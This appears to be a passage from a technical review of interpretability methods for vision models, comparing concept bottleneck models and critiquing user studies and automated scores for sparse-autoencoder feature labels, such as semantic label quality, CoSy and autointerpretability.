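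The backbones also differed in the comparison at equal NCC. M-CBM, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM used networks trained on the target dataset, while DN-CBM used CLIP because it can label its features only in CLIP's space. This seems a minor handicap, at least on ImageNet, where a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-B/16 reaches 80.2%, compared with 76.15% for the ResNet-50 that the other methods used.

But a backbone that works well when the classifier uses all its activations may still do badly when each class can use only a few scores. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests of random concept layers at an NEC of 5, replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with a network trained on the dataset raised accuracy from 18% to 41% on ImageNet, and from 25% to 69% on CUB. These gains came from the backbone, not from better features or labels. The backbone could also explain much of M-CBM's lead over DN-CBM. M-CBM works with any backbone,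 so training it on CLIP's activations would separate the effect of the backbone from that of the features and labels, but De Santis and colleagues did not include such a test.

The closest to a like-for-like comparison combines results from two papers that used CLIP's ResNet-50. Srivastava and colleagues measured LF-CBM at an NEC of 5, and De Santis and colleagues measured DN-CBM at an NCC of 5, a slightly looser limit. LF-CBM was more accurate on ImageNet (52.88% against 46.71%), but DN-CBM was more accurate on CUB (38.21% against 31.35%). On this evidence, neither method is clearly better under a tight limit with the same backbone.

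Other rankings mix models that limit the number of concepts per class with models that don't, without making this clear. Gong and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB with CLIP's ResNet-50, and reported average accuracies of 76.88% for PCBM-ReD, 74.49% for DN-CBM and 73.71% for VLG-CBM. Their three figures for VLG-CBM are identical to the averages Srivastava and colleagues published for limits of 5 to 30 concepts per class. The DN-CBM and PCBM-ReD models had no such limit. VLG-CBM may therefore rank below the other two more because of its limit than because of the quality of its concepts.

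### Accuracy and the truth of labels

DN-CBM's accuracy does not depend on its labels. In PCBM-ReD, a different phrase would give a different direction, but the choice has little effect with 650 or more phrases per image. The labels matter more in M-CBM, because GPT-4.1 uses them to annotate the images that train the detectors. M-CBM is more accurate with real words than with random ones at a low NCC, which shows that its labels carry useful information about the classes.

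However, a label can give useful information about the classes without correctly describing the feature. If the water feature has the label "duck", M-CBM replaces it with something closer to a duck detector. That is probably more useful than a water detector for classifying birds, so the false label could make the classifier more accurate than the true one would.

A short list of concepts does not make up for this either. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) argue that a model can be accurate and sparse while relying on concepts that are wrong for the image, and that the effect is equivalent to leakage. For example, a CBM might correctly classify a mallard, with an ideal NCC, using just three concepts that are all false for the image: "hooked beak", "red crown" and "long legs".

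They therefore also measure precision, the share of an image's active concepts that human annotators marked as present. Precision would be zero in this example. Across the CBMs they tested, higher accuracy often came with lower precision.

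## What people say about the features and their labels

A classifier can be accurate even if the labels on its features are false, so some researchers have asked people to look at the features and judge the labels. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that evaluations of SAEs for image models very often skip this step. They ran a survey to validate an automatic score, which the next section covers.

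### Rating the photographs and the word

Rao and colleagues tested 15 features from the SAE behind DN-CBM and 9 units from CLIP's output vector. They sorted the 8,192 features by the cosine similarity between each feature's dictionary vector and its label, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. They labelled the raw units with CLIP-Dissect, sorted them by its similarity score and drew three from each of the corresponding top, middle and bottom groups.

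For each feature or unit, participants saw its label and a grid of twelve photographs, the four that activated it most in each of three collections (ImageNet, Places365 and the SAE's own training set). They rated from 1 to 5 whether the photographs shared a recognisable concept, and whether the label described that concept accurately. Anyone who found no shared concept could answer "not applicable" to the second question. Rao and colleagues circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

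The SAE features generally scored higher than the raw units on both questions. Features less similar to their labels had less consistent photographs, and their labels tended to fit less well.

The photographs looked less consistent at the bottom of the ranking than at the top, which would not happen if low similarity only meant that the vocabulary lacked the right word. Some features near the bottom therefore probably have no concept that a person could name, and a longer word list would not help them. Rao and colleagues draw the same conclusion about part of the low group.

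The comparison with raw units is less clear for the labels than for the photographs, because the SAE features and the raw units were labelled by different methods. CLIP-Dissect, which labelled the raw units, may have chosen worse words. Labelling the SAE features with CLIP-Dissect too would have separated the effect of the labelling method from that of the features themselves. The samples are also very small, since each group's result rests on five features or three units, however many people rated them. Participants also saw the label while they judged the photographs, which could have helped them find a common theme.

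A later study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), changed parts of this design. The researchers worried that authors are biased judges of their own features, so they recruited 16 students with no specialised knowledge of the field through an online platform. Each student spent about two hours answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether a feature was interpretable. This tests whether a feature has a recognisable concept, but not whether its label is right.

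In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) match words to patches instead of whole images to avoid labels that describe a feature's surroundings. A feature active on licence plates, for example, may otherwise get the label "car". They report that a user study supported their labels. Participants rating whole photographs would probably miss this kind of error, because "car" looks right for twelve pictures of cars. To notice it, they would need to see where in each picture the feature is active.

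### Rating whole explanations

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers, also recruited internally, to rate explanations instead of features. Each volunteer saw ten images with the predicted class and the top concepts behind the prediction. The images came from five datasets that people can judge with common knowledge: ImageNet, food, human actions, birds and flowers. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visually identifiable, whether they described the image faithfully, and whether there was a clear causal relationship between explanation and prediction.

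The explanations came from PCBM-ReD, from LaBo, or from a version of PCBM-ReD without the step in which a language model scores the candidate concepts. Each volunteer saw two of the three. The full PCBM-ReD got the highest overall ratings on all three statements, although LaBo did better on food. Gong and colleagues report that the overall differences were statistically significant for every pair of methods.

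LaBo's phrases come from a language model that has not seen the images, so LaBo's low rating for visibility is unsurprising. One sample explanation in the survey, for a foxglove, began with "is also known as the hollyhock". Nobody could check this against the picture because it is a claim about the plant's name. It is also false, since the hollyhock is a different plant.

The advantage over the unfiltered version is harder to interpret. The filter selects for visible, distinctive concepts and against background, and the survey asked volunteers whether the concepts were visible and a good reason for the prediction. Gong and colleagues had in effect selected the concepts by criteria close to those the volunteers used to rate them. The result shows that the filter works as intended, but it would have been the same even if the classifier had relied on background that the filter removed.

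Volunteers also could not tell whether the features described had caused the prediction. They saw one image, one class and a few phrases, so they could only judge whether the phrases were sensible reasons for choosing the class. For a mallard on a pond, they would rate "glossy green head" high and "calm water" low, even if the prediction had depended on the water. All the predictions in the survey were correct, which makes sensible reasons easy to believe. Wrong predictions would have been a harder test, and users need explanations most when a prediction is wrong.

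### A score for how similar the images are

The largest of these studies had no labels at all. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted an automatic measure of whether a feature is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one thing. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

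$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of feature $j$ on image $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$, computed with a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. The paper's text describes a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This must be a mistake, because a feature active on 1% of images could then never score above about 0.0001, whereas the paper reports scores up to 1.00.

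Suppose the water feature has activations of 1.0 on a duck pond, 0.8 on an empty lake and 0.5 on the open sea. The similarities are 0.5 between pond and lake, 0.3 between pond and sea, and 0.6 between lake and sea. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.24) / 1.7, or about 0.46. Images that don't activate the feature don't affect the score.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, two sets of 16 images and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each set contained the images that most strongly activated one feature or raw unit. In total, 71 people judged 1,000 pairs of sets, with three answers per pair. The majority chose the set with the higher score in 79% of pairs.

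Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the scores were:

| Difference in score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 81% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 85% |
| above 0.5 | 93% or more |

People and the score agreed on 79% of pairs overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That figure reflects the study's choice to include similar numbers of pairs at each distance in score, whereas most features have scores that are closer together. In the two CLIP SAEs from which the study drew its features, the average scores were 0.19 and 0.23, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.19, so two features picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. At that distance, people and the score disagreed about three times in ten. The score is therefore better for comparing large groups of features than for choosing between two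 of them.

Raw CLIP units scored about 0.01, far lower than SAE features, and their scores hardly varied from one unit to the next. The way the score is calculated probably causes part of this gap. An ordinary unit activates at least slightly on almost every image, so almost every pair of images gets some weight, and the score comes close to the average similarity of two random photographs. A raw unit whose 16 strongest images all showed koalas might still score 0.01. The human judgements don't have this problem, because people saw only the strongest images, but Pach and colleagues report agreement by distance, not by type of feature.

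Features for narrow subjects also tend to score higher. Features with scores around 0.9 responded to close-ups of koalas and to hockey. Rao and colleagues' "asleep" feature, which was active on sleeping animals of different species, would probably score much lower, although people would recognise the concept immediately. The score also doesn't depend on the label, so the koala feature would have the same score if it were labelled "eucalyptus".

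### How many concepts a person can use

Even accurate labels are of little use if there are too many for a reader to take in. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 people on Mechanical Turk in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained a classifier for 365 kinds of scene using weighted sums of concepts, as in CBMs. The concepts were objects and parts that people had annotated in the images, such as "bed" and "sofa", so the accuracy of the labels was not in doubt.

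Three groups of participants worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. They marked each concept as present or absent in an image, and the interface used their answers to compute scores for four possible classes. They then had to say which class the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Classifier's choice predicted |
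|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' answers gave the classifier's choice the highest score. The figure would have been 100% if they had recognised every concept correctly, because the researchers used only images for which the true concepts gave the right class. Mistakes in recognising concepts lowered it by more than a third, to less than five points above the result for a handful of examples. Standard deviations between participants were 22 to 30 points, so that difference may not mean much.

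Participants then chose their preferred explanation length, knowing that longer explanations matched the classifier more often. From options of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based on these preferences. The recognition results have no threshold at 32, and their largest drop is between 8 and 16 concepts.

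By this standard, many CBMs use too many concepts for people to use them all. LF-CBM's 4,238 concepts per ImageNet image are more than a hundred times the limit. Schrodi and colleagues' alternative is within the limit on ImageNet, with 21 concepts, but needs about 51 on Places365 and 81 on birds. De Santis and colleagues' caps of 5 to 30 contributing concepts are also within the limit, though they count the concepts for one class at a time. A reader who only glances at the top five reasons has an easier task than these participants, who had to check every concept, but is also trusting the classifier to have recognised the concepts correctly.

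### What the raters could not see

Rao and colleagues showed participants only the images that activated each feature most strongly. If the twelve photographs for the water feature all showed ducks on ponds, a careful participant would give "duck" the top rating. Photographs of empty lakes might rank a few hundred places lower, where the activation is weaker but still enough to raise the score for "mallard". Participants also saw no images that failed to activate the feature, so they could not learn that a duck on a lawn doesn't activate it. Drawing images from three datasets gives some protection against such mistakes, since a dataset of scenes is likely to include a lake without ducks.

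The choice of image collection can change a label completely. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same 123 units with two different image collections, using NetDissect, an older method that compares units with human annotations. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. One unit was labelled "pool-table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Some of these units may respond to several things, but a person who saw only the images from one collection that activated a unit most strongly could easily find that collection's label convincing.

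Agreement on a label does not show that the classifier used the feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined explanations of the class "bathroom" by the concepts "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". Most people would accept at least the first two as good reasons. Yet when the researchers trained linear classifiers on a network's activations, all five concepts were harder to detect than the bathroom itself. It seems unlikely that a network could reliably recognise bathrooms from things it recognises less well. More likely, some of these concepts tend to occur in pictures that the network has already identified by other means.

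A good reply to some of this is that explanations are for people. A concept is by definition something that a person can recognise, so people, not DINOv2, should judge whether a set of images has a concept in common and whether "duck" is true of a given photograph. On this view, the ratings measure part of the goal directly, and an explanation that nobody understood would fail even if it were numerically exact.

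The reply is right about recognisability, but readers also draw conclusions from an explanation, such as how the classifier will handle a mallard on grass. A user study can test these conclusions by asking people to predict what the classifier will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a study with familiar classes and human-annotated concepts, and even then the explanations helped people little more than example images did.

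## Testing whether a label predicts the feature on new images

If a label accurately describes its feature, someone who has only the label should be able to tell which new images activate the feature. A person or model reads the label and marks the images that fit it. The experimenter then compares these marks with the feature's activations, so nobody has to judge whether the label sounds right. The test can also include images that activate the feature weakly or not at all, which participants in the user studies did not see.

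Recall is the share of activating images that the judge marks, and precision is the share of marked images that activate the feature. Suppose the water feature is active on 100 test images, of which 60 show ducks on water and 40 show empty lakes. It is inactive on another 100, of which 5 show ducks on grass. A judge with the label "duck" would mark 65 images, and 60 of them would be right. Recall is then 60% and precision 92%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

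$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here the score is 0.73. With the label "water", the judge would mark almost exactly the right images and score close to 1. The test therefore shows that the original label is false, but only because the collection contains empty lakes.

### Semantic label quality

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, adapted this test from language models to image models and called it semantic label quality. They used three image collections: SynthFace (realistic computer-generated faces), Hancock (microscope images of head and neck tumours) and BigEarthNet (satellite images of Europe). For each collection, they trained an SAE on one vector per image. The SAEs had 512 features for the faces and satellite images and 768 for the tumours.

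GPT-4.1 compared images that activate a feature with images that don't, and wrote a short label for the difference. It then received the label with up to 200 held-out images, half of which activated the feature, and marked whether the concept was present in each. Any activation above zero counted as active. Guessing would give an F1 score of 50%.

The published scores seem to be averages over the two answers, "present" and "absent". The label "Old Wooden Interior Background" had a precision of 76%, a recall of 55% and an F1 of 43%. An ordinary F1 score lies between precision and recall, so it could not be 43%. Averaging each measure over both answers would give these figures if the judge found about 10 of 100 activating images and raised no false alarms. The label was probably far too narrow for its feature.

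### Which examples produce a good label

Meissen and colleagues used the score to compare ways of writing labels. With a single example image, labels for the face features scored 48.2%, no better than guessing. With 24 examples they scored 60.9%, and most of the gain came from the first eight. The improvement was smaller on the tumour images (64.3% to 68.1%) and the satellite images (63.4% to 69.7%).

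It also mattered how strongly the example images activated the feature:

| Activating images shown | SynthFace | Hancock | BigEarthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the top 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Random, from the top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Random, from the top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On the two collections of real images, labels based on the most strongly activating images were the worst, about six points below the best setting. Meissen and colleagues think that such images are often outliers. One feature responded to pale staining in tissue, and they suggest that such a feature may activate most strongly on empty slides, which are also pale. The most strongly activating images also tend to resemble one another, which makes it harder for the model to find what all the activating images share. SynthFace has few outliers because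 a program rendered every face from the same kind of 3D model.

M-CBM and PCBM-ReD both follow the common practice of labelling a feature from the images that activate it most strongly. Using a random sample from the upper half of the activating images would take no extra work and, on this evidence, would often give a better label.

The choice of non-activating images had effects of a similar size:

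| Non-activating images shown | SynthFace | Hancock | BigEarthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Look-alikes, matched on the backbone's vector | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Look-alikes, matched on all features | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

To find look-alikes, Meissen and colleagues shifted an activating image's vector until the feature was inactive, then looked for the real image nearest to the result. This should give an image that differs only in the concept, but the labels were worse than those made without comparison images. Their explanation is that real images differing in just one respect are rare. The nearest image probably differs in several ways, and the labelling model may name the wrong difference.

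The result may be weaker evidence against M-CBM than it seems. M-CBM takes half of its non-activating images from look-alikes, and this score may not capture their benefit. For example, a duck on grass helps the labelling model reject "duck" as a label for the water feature. But if the test images contain hardly any ducks on grass, a judge given the label "duck" would still do well, and the better label would score only slightly higher.

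Meissen and colleagues made the generated images with a diffusion model that turns a vector back into a picture. They shifted one vector to a high and a low activation of the feature and generated a picture from each. This worked best for faces, where glasses or a hat can be removed without changing anything else. It was the worst method for tumour tissue and also did poorly on satellite images. Many features in satellite images describe the whole image, and it is unclear what a picture of open water should show once the water is removed.

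Even with the better methods, most labels were mediocre. Of the 512 face features, 116 scored above 75% with both random and generated comparison images, while 281 did not reach 75% with either. The successes included "Eyeglasses" (98.5%) and "Nighttime outdoor lighting" (95%). Among the tumour features, "Blurred tissue architecture" also scored 95%. Blur is a fault in the image, but the high score is appropriate because a label can accurately describe an unwanted feature.

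### A check against known concepts

A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no nameable concept, or that the judge made mistakes. To tell these causes apart, Meissen and colleagues needed features with a known meaning. They took 14 attributes, such as "beard" and "headphones", recorded by the program that made the faces, and trained a linear probe for each. They then treated each probe's direction as a feature and labelled it in the usual way.

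The generated labels scored 85.2% on average with random comparison images and 87.5% with generated ones. The true names scored 88.2%, short of 100% at least partly because the probes detect the attributes imperfectly. Since the generated labels scored almost as well as the true names, GPT-4.1 can find a good label for a direction that tracks one familiar attribute. Poor labelling by GPT-4.1 therefore probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores of SAE features. However, these 14 attributes are easy to name, and SAE features may be harder.

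The generated labels averaged 85.2%, only three points below the 88.2% for the true names, even though some were wrong. Most were right, such as "Wearing Glasses" for eyeglasses. But the direction for red lipstick got the label "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for dark hair got "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", which is also true of a person with blonde hair. Several labels could therefore be plainly wrong even when two labelling methods differ by only a few points.

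### Rare features and balanced tests

Half of the images in these tests activate the feature, whereas in a normal collection very few do. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and a judge given its label recognises 90% of the activating images and rejects 90% of the others (a specificity of 90%). On a balanced test with 100 images of each kind, the judge marks 90 activating images and 10 others as activating, so precision and recall are both 90% and F1 is 0.90.

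On all 10,000 images, the judge marks the same 90 activating images, but also 10% of the 9,900 others, which is 990. Precision is now

$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} = 8.3\%$$

and F1 is about 0.15. The label and the judge's abilities are the same as before. Only the share of activating images has changed.

Which figure matters depends on how the label is used. Someone reading the explanation of a single prediction already knows that the feature is active, so the relevant measure is recall, and the label is true of the image nine times out of ten. But someone who expects the feature to be active on every image that fits the label will be wrong 11 times out of 12.

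Meissen and colleagues balanced their test sets to save money and so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. In their SAEs for faces and satellite images, 20 of 512 features are active on an average image, so the average feature is active on about 4% of images. If recall and specificity were both 69%, close to the average for the best face labels, only about 8% of the images that fit a label would activate its feature.

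One can correct for the balancing by weighting each inactive test image by the number of inactive images it represents. In the example, each of the 100 inactive images represents 99, so 10 false alarms become 990. With so few images, however, the corrected precision is very noisy. If recall stayed at 90%, precision would be 100% with no false alarms but 48% with one. Testing a label for a rare feature therefore requires many more inactive images than active ones.

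### A wrong label that usually fits

No choice of sample size helps if the wrong concept nearly always accompanies the right one. Meissen and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Let $\phi$ be the F1 score of the feature as a detector of its true concept, and let $c$ be the overlap between the true concept and the one in the label, meaning the share of images with either concept that also have the other. If precision equals recall and the feature's errors are unrelated to the overlap, the measured score is roughly

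$$F_1 \approx c \cdot \phi$$

Suppose the water feature detects water with a score of 0.95. In a collection where 90% of the pictures of water contain ducks and 90% of the pictures of ducks contain water, the incorrect label "duck" would still score about 0.86 for this feature. A less reliable feature with a correct label could have the same score, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the label is wrong or the feature is less reliable. The high scores for "Eyeglasses" and similar labels are persuasive partly because a computer-generated face can have glasses in any setting, so few other properties tend to appear with them.

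### Which scoring rules pass basic checks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) noticed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many tests of labels, from user studies to automated ones, compare the same two lists: the activation of a unit or feature on each image, and whether the label is true of that image. The tests mostly differ in how they turn the two lists into one number, and the paper compares 18 ways to do this.

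A good rule should give a lower score to a label that is too narrow or too broad. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues randomly deleted half of the correct concept's positive marks. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the positive marks by marking random images as positive. A rule passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in a simulation with ideal units.

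Five rules passed: F1, the closely related intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, recall, precision and AUC failed. AUC here is the chance that the label fits a random activating image better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half.

Failures came mainly from rare activation. Take the feature that is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and compare a perfect label with one that is also true of 100 other images. The second label is twice as broad as it should be:

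| Scoring rule | Perfect label | Label twice too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 |
| F1 on all images | 1 | 0.67 |
| F1 on a balanced sample | 1 | about 0.995 |

The drop in accuracy and AUC shrinks further as the feature gets rarer. Every rule except recall passed the extra-labels test on units active on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features are usually much rarer than that.

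The last row shows why semantic label quality does not get the full benefit of F1. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated F1 on unbalanced data, but a balanced sample of 200 images would include only about one of the 100 extra images, so the label's excess breadth would barely affect the score. Similarly, they found that correlation passed easily on a uniform sample but failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the strongest activations.

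User studies that show only the images that activate a feature most strongly measure recall but not precision. If every photograph shown for the water feature contained a lake, participants would have to give the label "outdoor scene" full marks, even though it also fits scenes without water.

In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function is known, mostly in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether each rule scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), F1 (0.81) and AUC (0.77). Correlation on samples weighted towards strong activations fell to 0.66. They caution that final-layer units may differ from hidden ones, and that passing the two tests does not guarantee that a rule is good. The tests add and remove images at random, or by moving to a broader category,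 so they don't cover a label like "duck" that fits most of the right images for the wrong reason.

### Generating images from the label

Instead of judging existing images, one can generate new ones from the label and check whether they activate the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL to make 50 pictures for each label. They compared the activations on these pictures, $A_1$, with those on ordinary photographs, $A_0$, using

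$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The first measure is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph does. The second is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on 50 output units from each of four classifiers, whose correct labels are simply the class names. The correct names had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for hidden units in six models. Labels from CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95. Labels from MILAN, an older method that writes free-form descriptions, had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to chance. MILAN often writes labels like "white areas"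 or "similar patterns". A text-to-image model can hardly draw these, so the low scores may be partly due to the generator. Kopf and colleagues respond that a label should be understandable in the first place.

Their check only shows that the method can tell a correct label from an unrelated one. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that it has trouble with labels that are too narrow. The method counts every ordinary photograph as an example without the concept, though some will contain it by chance. Such incomplete data requires scoring rules that tolerate missing marks, and those rules fail the missing-labels test. "Mallard on a pond" could therefore score as well as "water" for the water feature, because every generated picture would contain water. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1.

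The label "duck" could also pass this test even if the feature responds to water. A text-to-image model learns from photographs in which ducks are usually on water, so it may well draw them there. One could ask for a duck on a lawn, but only if one already suspected water.

The benchmark may also favour labelling methods that resemble it. INVERT picks labels by maximising AUC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured it in their tests. *LINE* (2026), a more recent method, generates images of candidate concepts and evaluates its labels with the CoSy benchmark.

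### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a more demanding test from language models, in which the judge predicts how strongly each part of an image activates the feature. Their autointerpretability score works as follows:

1. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and the multimodal model LLaVA 1.5 describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
2. They take the ten images that activate the feature most. For five of them, the language model Gemma receives the captions and the activation of each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
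3. Gemma then receives this sentence with new captions, from the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation of all 160 squares without seeing the images.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Gemma's label for one feature was "primarily responds to green vegetation". The label scored 0.76, which is high for this test. But one of the squares Gemma derived the label from showed a blue sky with clouds and had an activation of 6, as high as a square with a green leaf. Squares showing feathers had an activation of 3, so "background behind the bird" might have been a better description. Gemma also predicted 9 for several squares of vegetation whose true activation was 5. Correlation ignores such differences in scale, so these errors had little effect on the score.

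#### The survey and the control

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16, excluding five who gave no specific description of either feature. The two features came from an SAE for bird photographs, one active on tree branches and the other on water. For each feature, participants looked at five images with the activations printed on them, described the concept, and then predicted low, medium or high activation for the squares of ten new images. This took 25 minutes on average, even with only two features.

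For 14 of the 20 new images, the researchers could compare how well people and Gemma predicted the squares. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The other six images did not activate the feature anywhere, which Gemma correctly predicted for four of them.

The interval includes both a weak and a very close relationship. A bigger limitation is that the two features were easy to name. Most participants wrote something like "branches" and "water surface", much as Gemma did. The survey shows that the same images tend to be difficult for people and Gemma, but it included no obscure features, so it can't show that the score separates them from understandable ones.

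The control experiment is more convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that Gemma's predictions depend on the content of each square's caption and the score is not just a product of the procedure. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.354 to −0.014. SAE features also scored higher than the backbone's own units, at 0.35 against 0.28 for units in the final layer of DINOv2.

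#### What a low score can mean

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three backbones and three datasets. Average scores were mostly low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations.

The captions may be partly responsible for low scores. Each one describes a small crop in general terms, so a feature for the curve of a beak could be clear in the image but missing from the text. The grid can also cut an object into pieces that LLaVA doesn't recognise. The choice of language model also affects the score. For the same SAE, the average was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma and 0.35 with a medium-sized one. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that errors from all these steps accumulate, so a low score need not mean that a feature is uninterpretable. They note that current multimodal models could do the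 whole task directly from the images.

Two of the three SAE designs were also not sparse by the usual standard, so there is no reason to expect each of their features to have its own clear meaning. The TopK versions kept 20% of 12,288 features active, or about 2,460, to rebuild vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. The ReLU versions had about half of their features active. Only the third design, which adds one feature at a time for 100 steps, was sparse. Its average score over the nine combinations was 0.35, compared with 0.26 for ReLU and 0.08 for TopK. The low TopK scores are therefore weak evidence about TopK SAEs with normal settings.

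#### Other metrics do not agree

Researchers often judge an SAE by reconstruction error, sparsity or the geometry of its dictionary vectors, because these are easy to compute. Chiaburu and colleagues found that none of these metrics correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score across the 27 combinations. Only three pairs of metrics correlated with each other beyond the study's threshold of 0.6, positive or negative. In one of these pairs, sparser SAEs more often had two nearly identical dictionary vectors, the opposite of what SAE theory would predict.

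The broad conclusion is plausible, since none of the metrics that take little compute involves a label or a judge, but some of the individual comparisons are weak. One metric, the share of feature pairs that are ever active together, was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 cases, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The monosemanticity score, which also disagreed, used the faulty printed formula, which probably explains why its values were far below those in the original paper.

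### Predicting M-CBM's own annotations

The tests so far checked whether a feature's label predicted its activations. M-CBM replaces each feature with a new detector, trained on GPT-4.1's answers about whether the labelled concept is present in an image. De Santis and colleagues therefore tested whether the detectors could predict GPT-4.1's answers on test images. They ran the same test on the version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept, using VLG-CBM's own concepts and annotations from Grounding DINO.

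The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to an image marked "present" than to one marked "absent". Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 50%.

| Method | CUB, all concepts | CUB, worst 10% | ISIC2018, all concepts | ISIC2018, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 62.03 | 45.60 | 73.37 | 52.92 |
| M-CBM | 90.04 | 79.05 | 80.57 | 66.98 |

On ImageNet, M-CBM scored 88.90%, and VLG-CBM required too much compute to run. De Santis and colleagues had expected M-CBM to do better because its concepts come from the backbone, so the backbone's activations should contain the information needed to detect them. The detectors for VLG-CBM's worst concepts did no better than guessing, so an explanation that relied on them would be nearly worthless.

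However, each method was tested on different concepts and against different annotations. VLG-CBM's low score could come from poor concepts or from inconsistent annotations by Grounding DINO. M-CBM's test images may also have been easier. Its annotated images activate the original feature either strongly or not at all, which leaves out most borderline cases. If the test annotations followed the same procedure, as the paper's description suggests, the detectors had to separate two groups that the backbone's activations already separated.

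De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a high score only shows that the concepts are learnable and consistent. Suppose GPT-4.1 marks "webbed feet" as present on every swimming bird, even when the feet are under water. The detector can learn to recognise swimming birds instead, agree with GPT-4.1 on nearly every test image, and score close to 100%. It would still miss the webbed feet of a duck standing on a dock. GPT-4.1 doesn't agree perfectly with human annotators, so it could make systematic errors of this kind.

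### One model as both writer and judge

GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the labels in the main experiments on semantic label quality. Gemma did both for the autointerpretability score, and GPT-4.1 both named M-CBM's concepts and marked the test images. Using one model for both tasks is convenient, but the model may repeat its own mistakes. If GPT-4.1 mistakes a certain red lipstick for black, it will write "Dark/Black Lipstick" and then find dark lipstick in the same kind of picture. The label would predict the activations well when GPT-4.1 judges the images, but badly when a person does.

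Meissen and colleagues provide some evidence on a milder form of this problem, in which a judge understands its own wording better than other wording. They had a second model, Qwen3-VL, label the face features, and GPT-4.1 judged these labels as well as its own. With random comparison images, Qwen's labels scored 66.9% and GPT-4.1's scored 65.9%, so the judge showed no sign of favouring its own wording. Without comparison images, Qwen's labels scored lower than GPT-4.1's (52.9% against 62.0%), but that probably reflects weaker labelling by Qwen.

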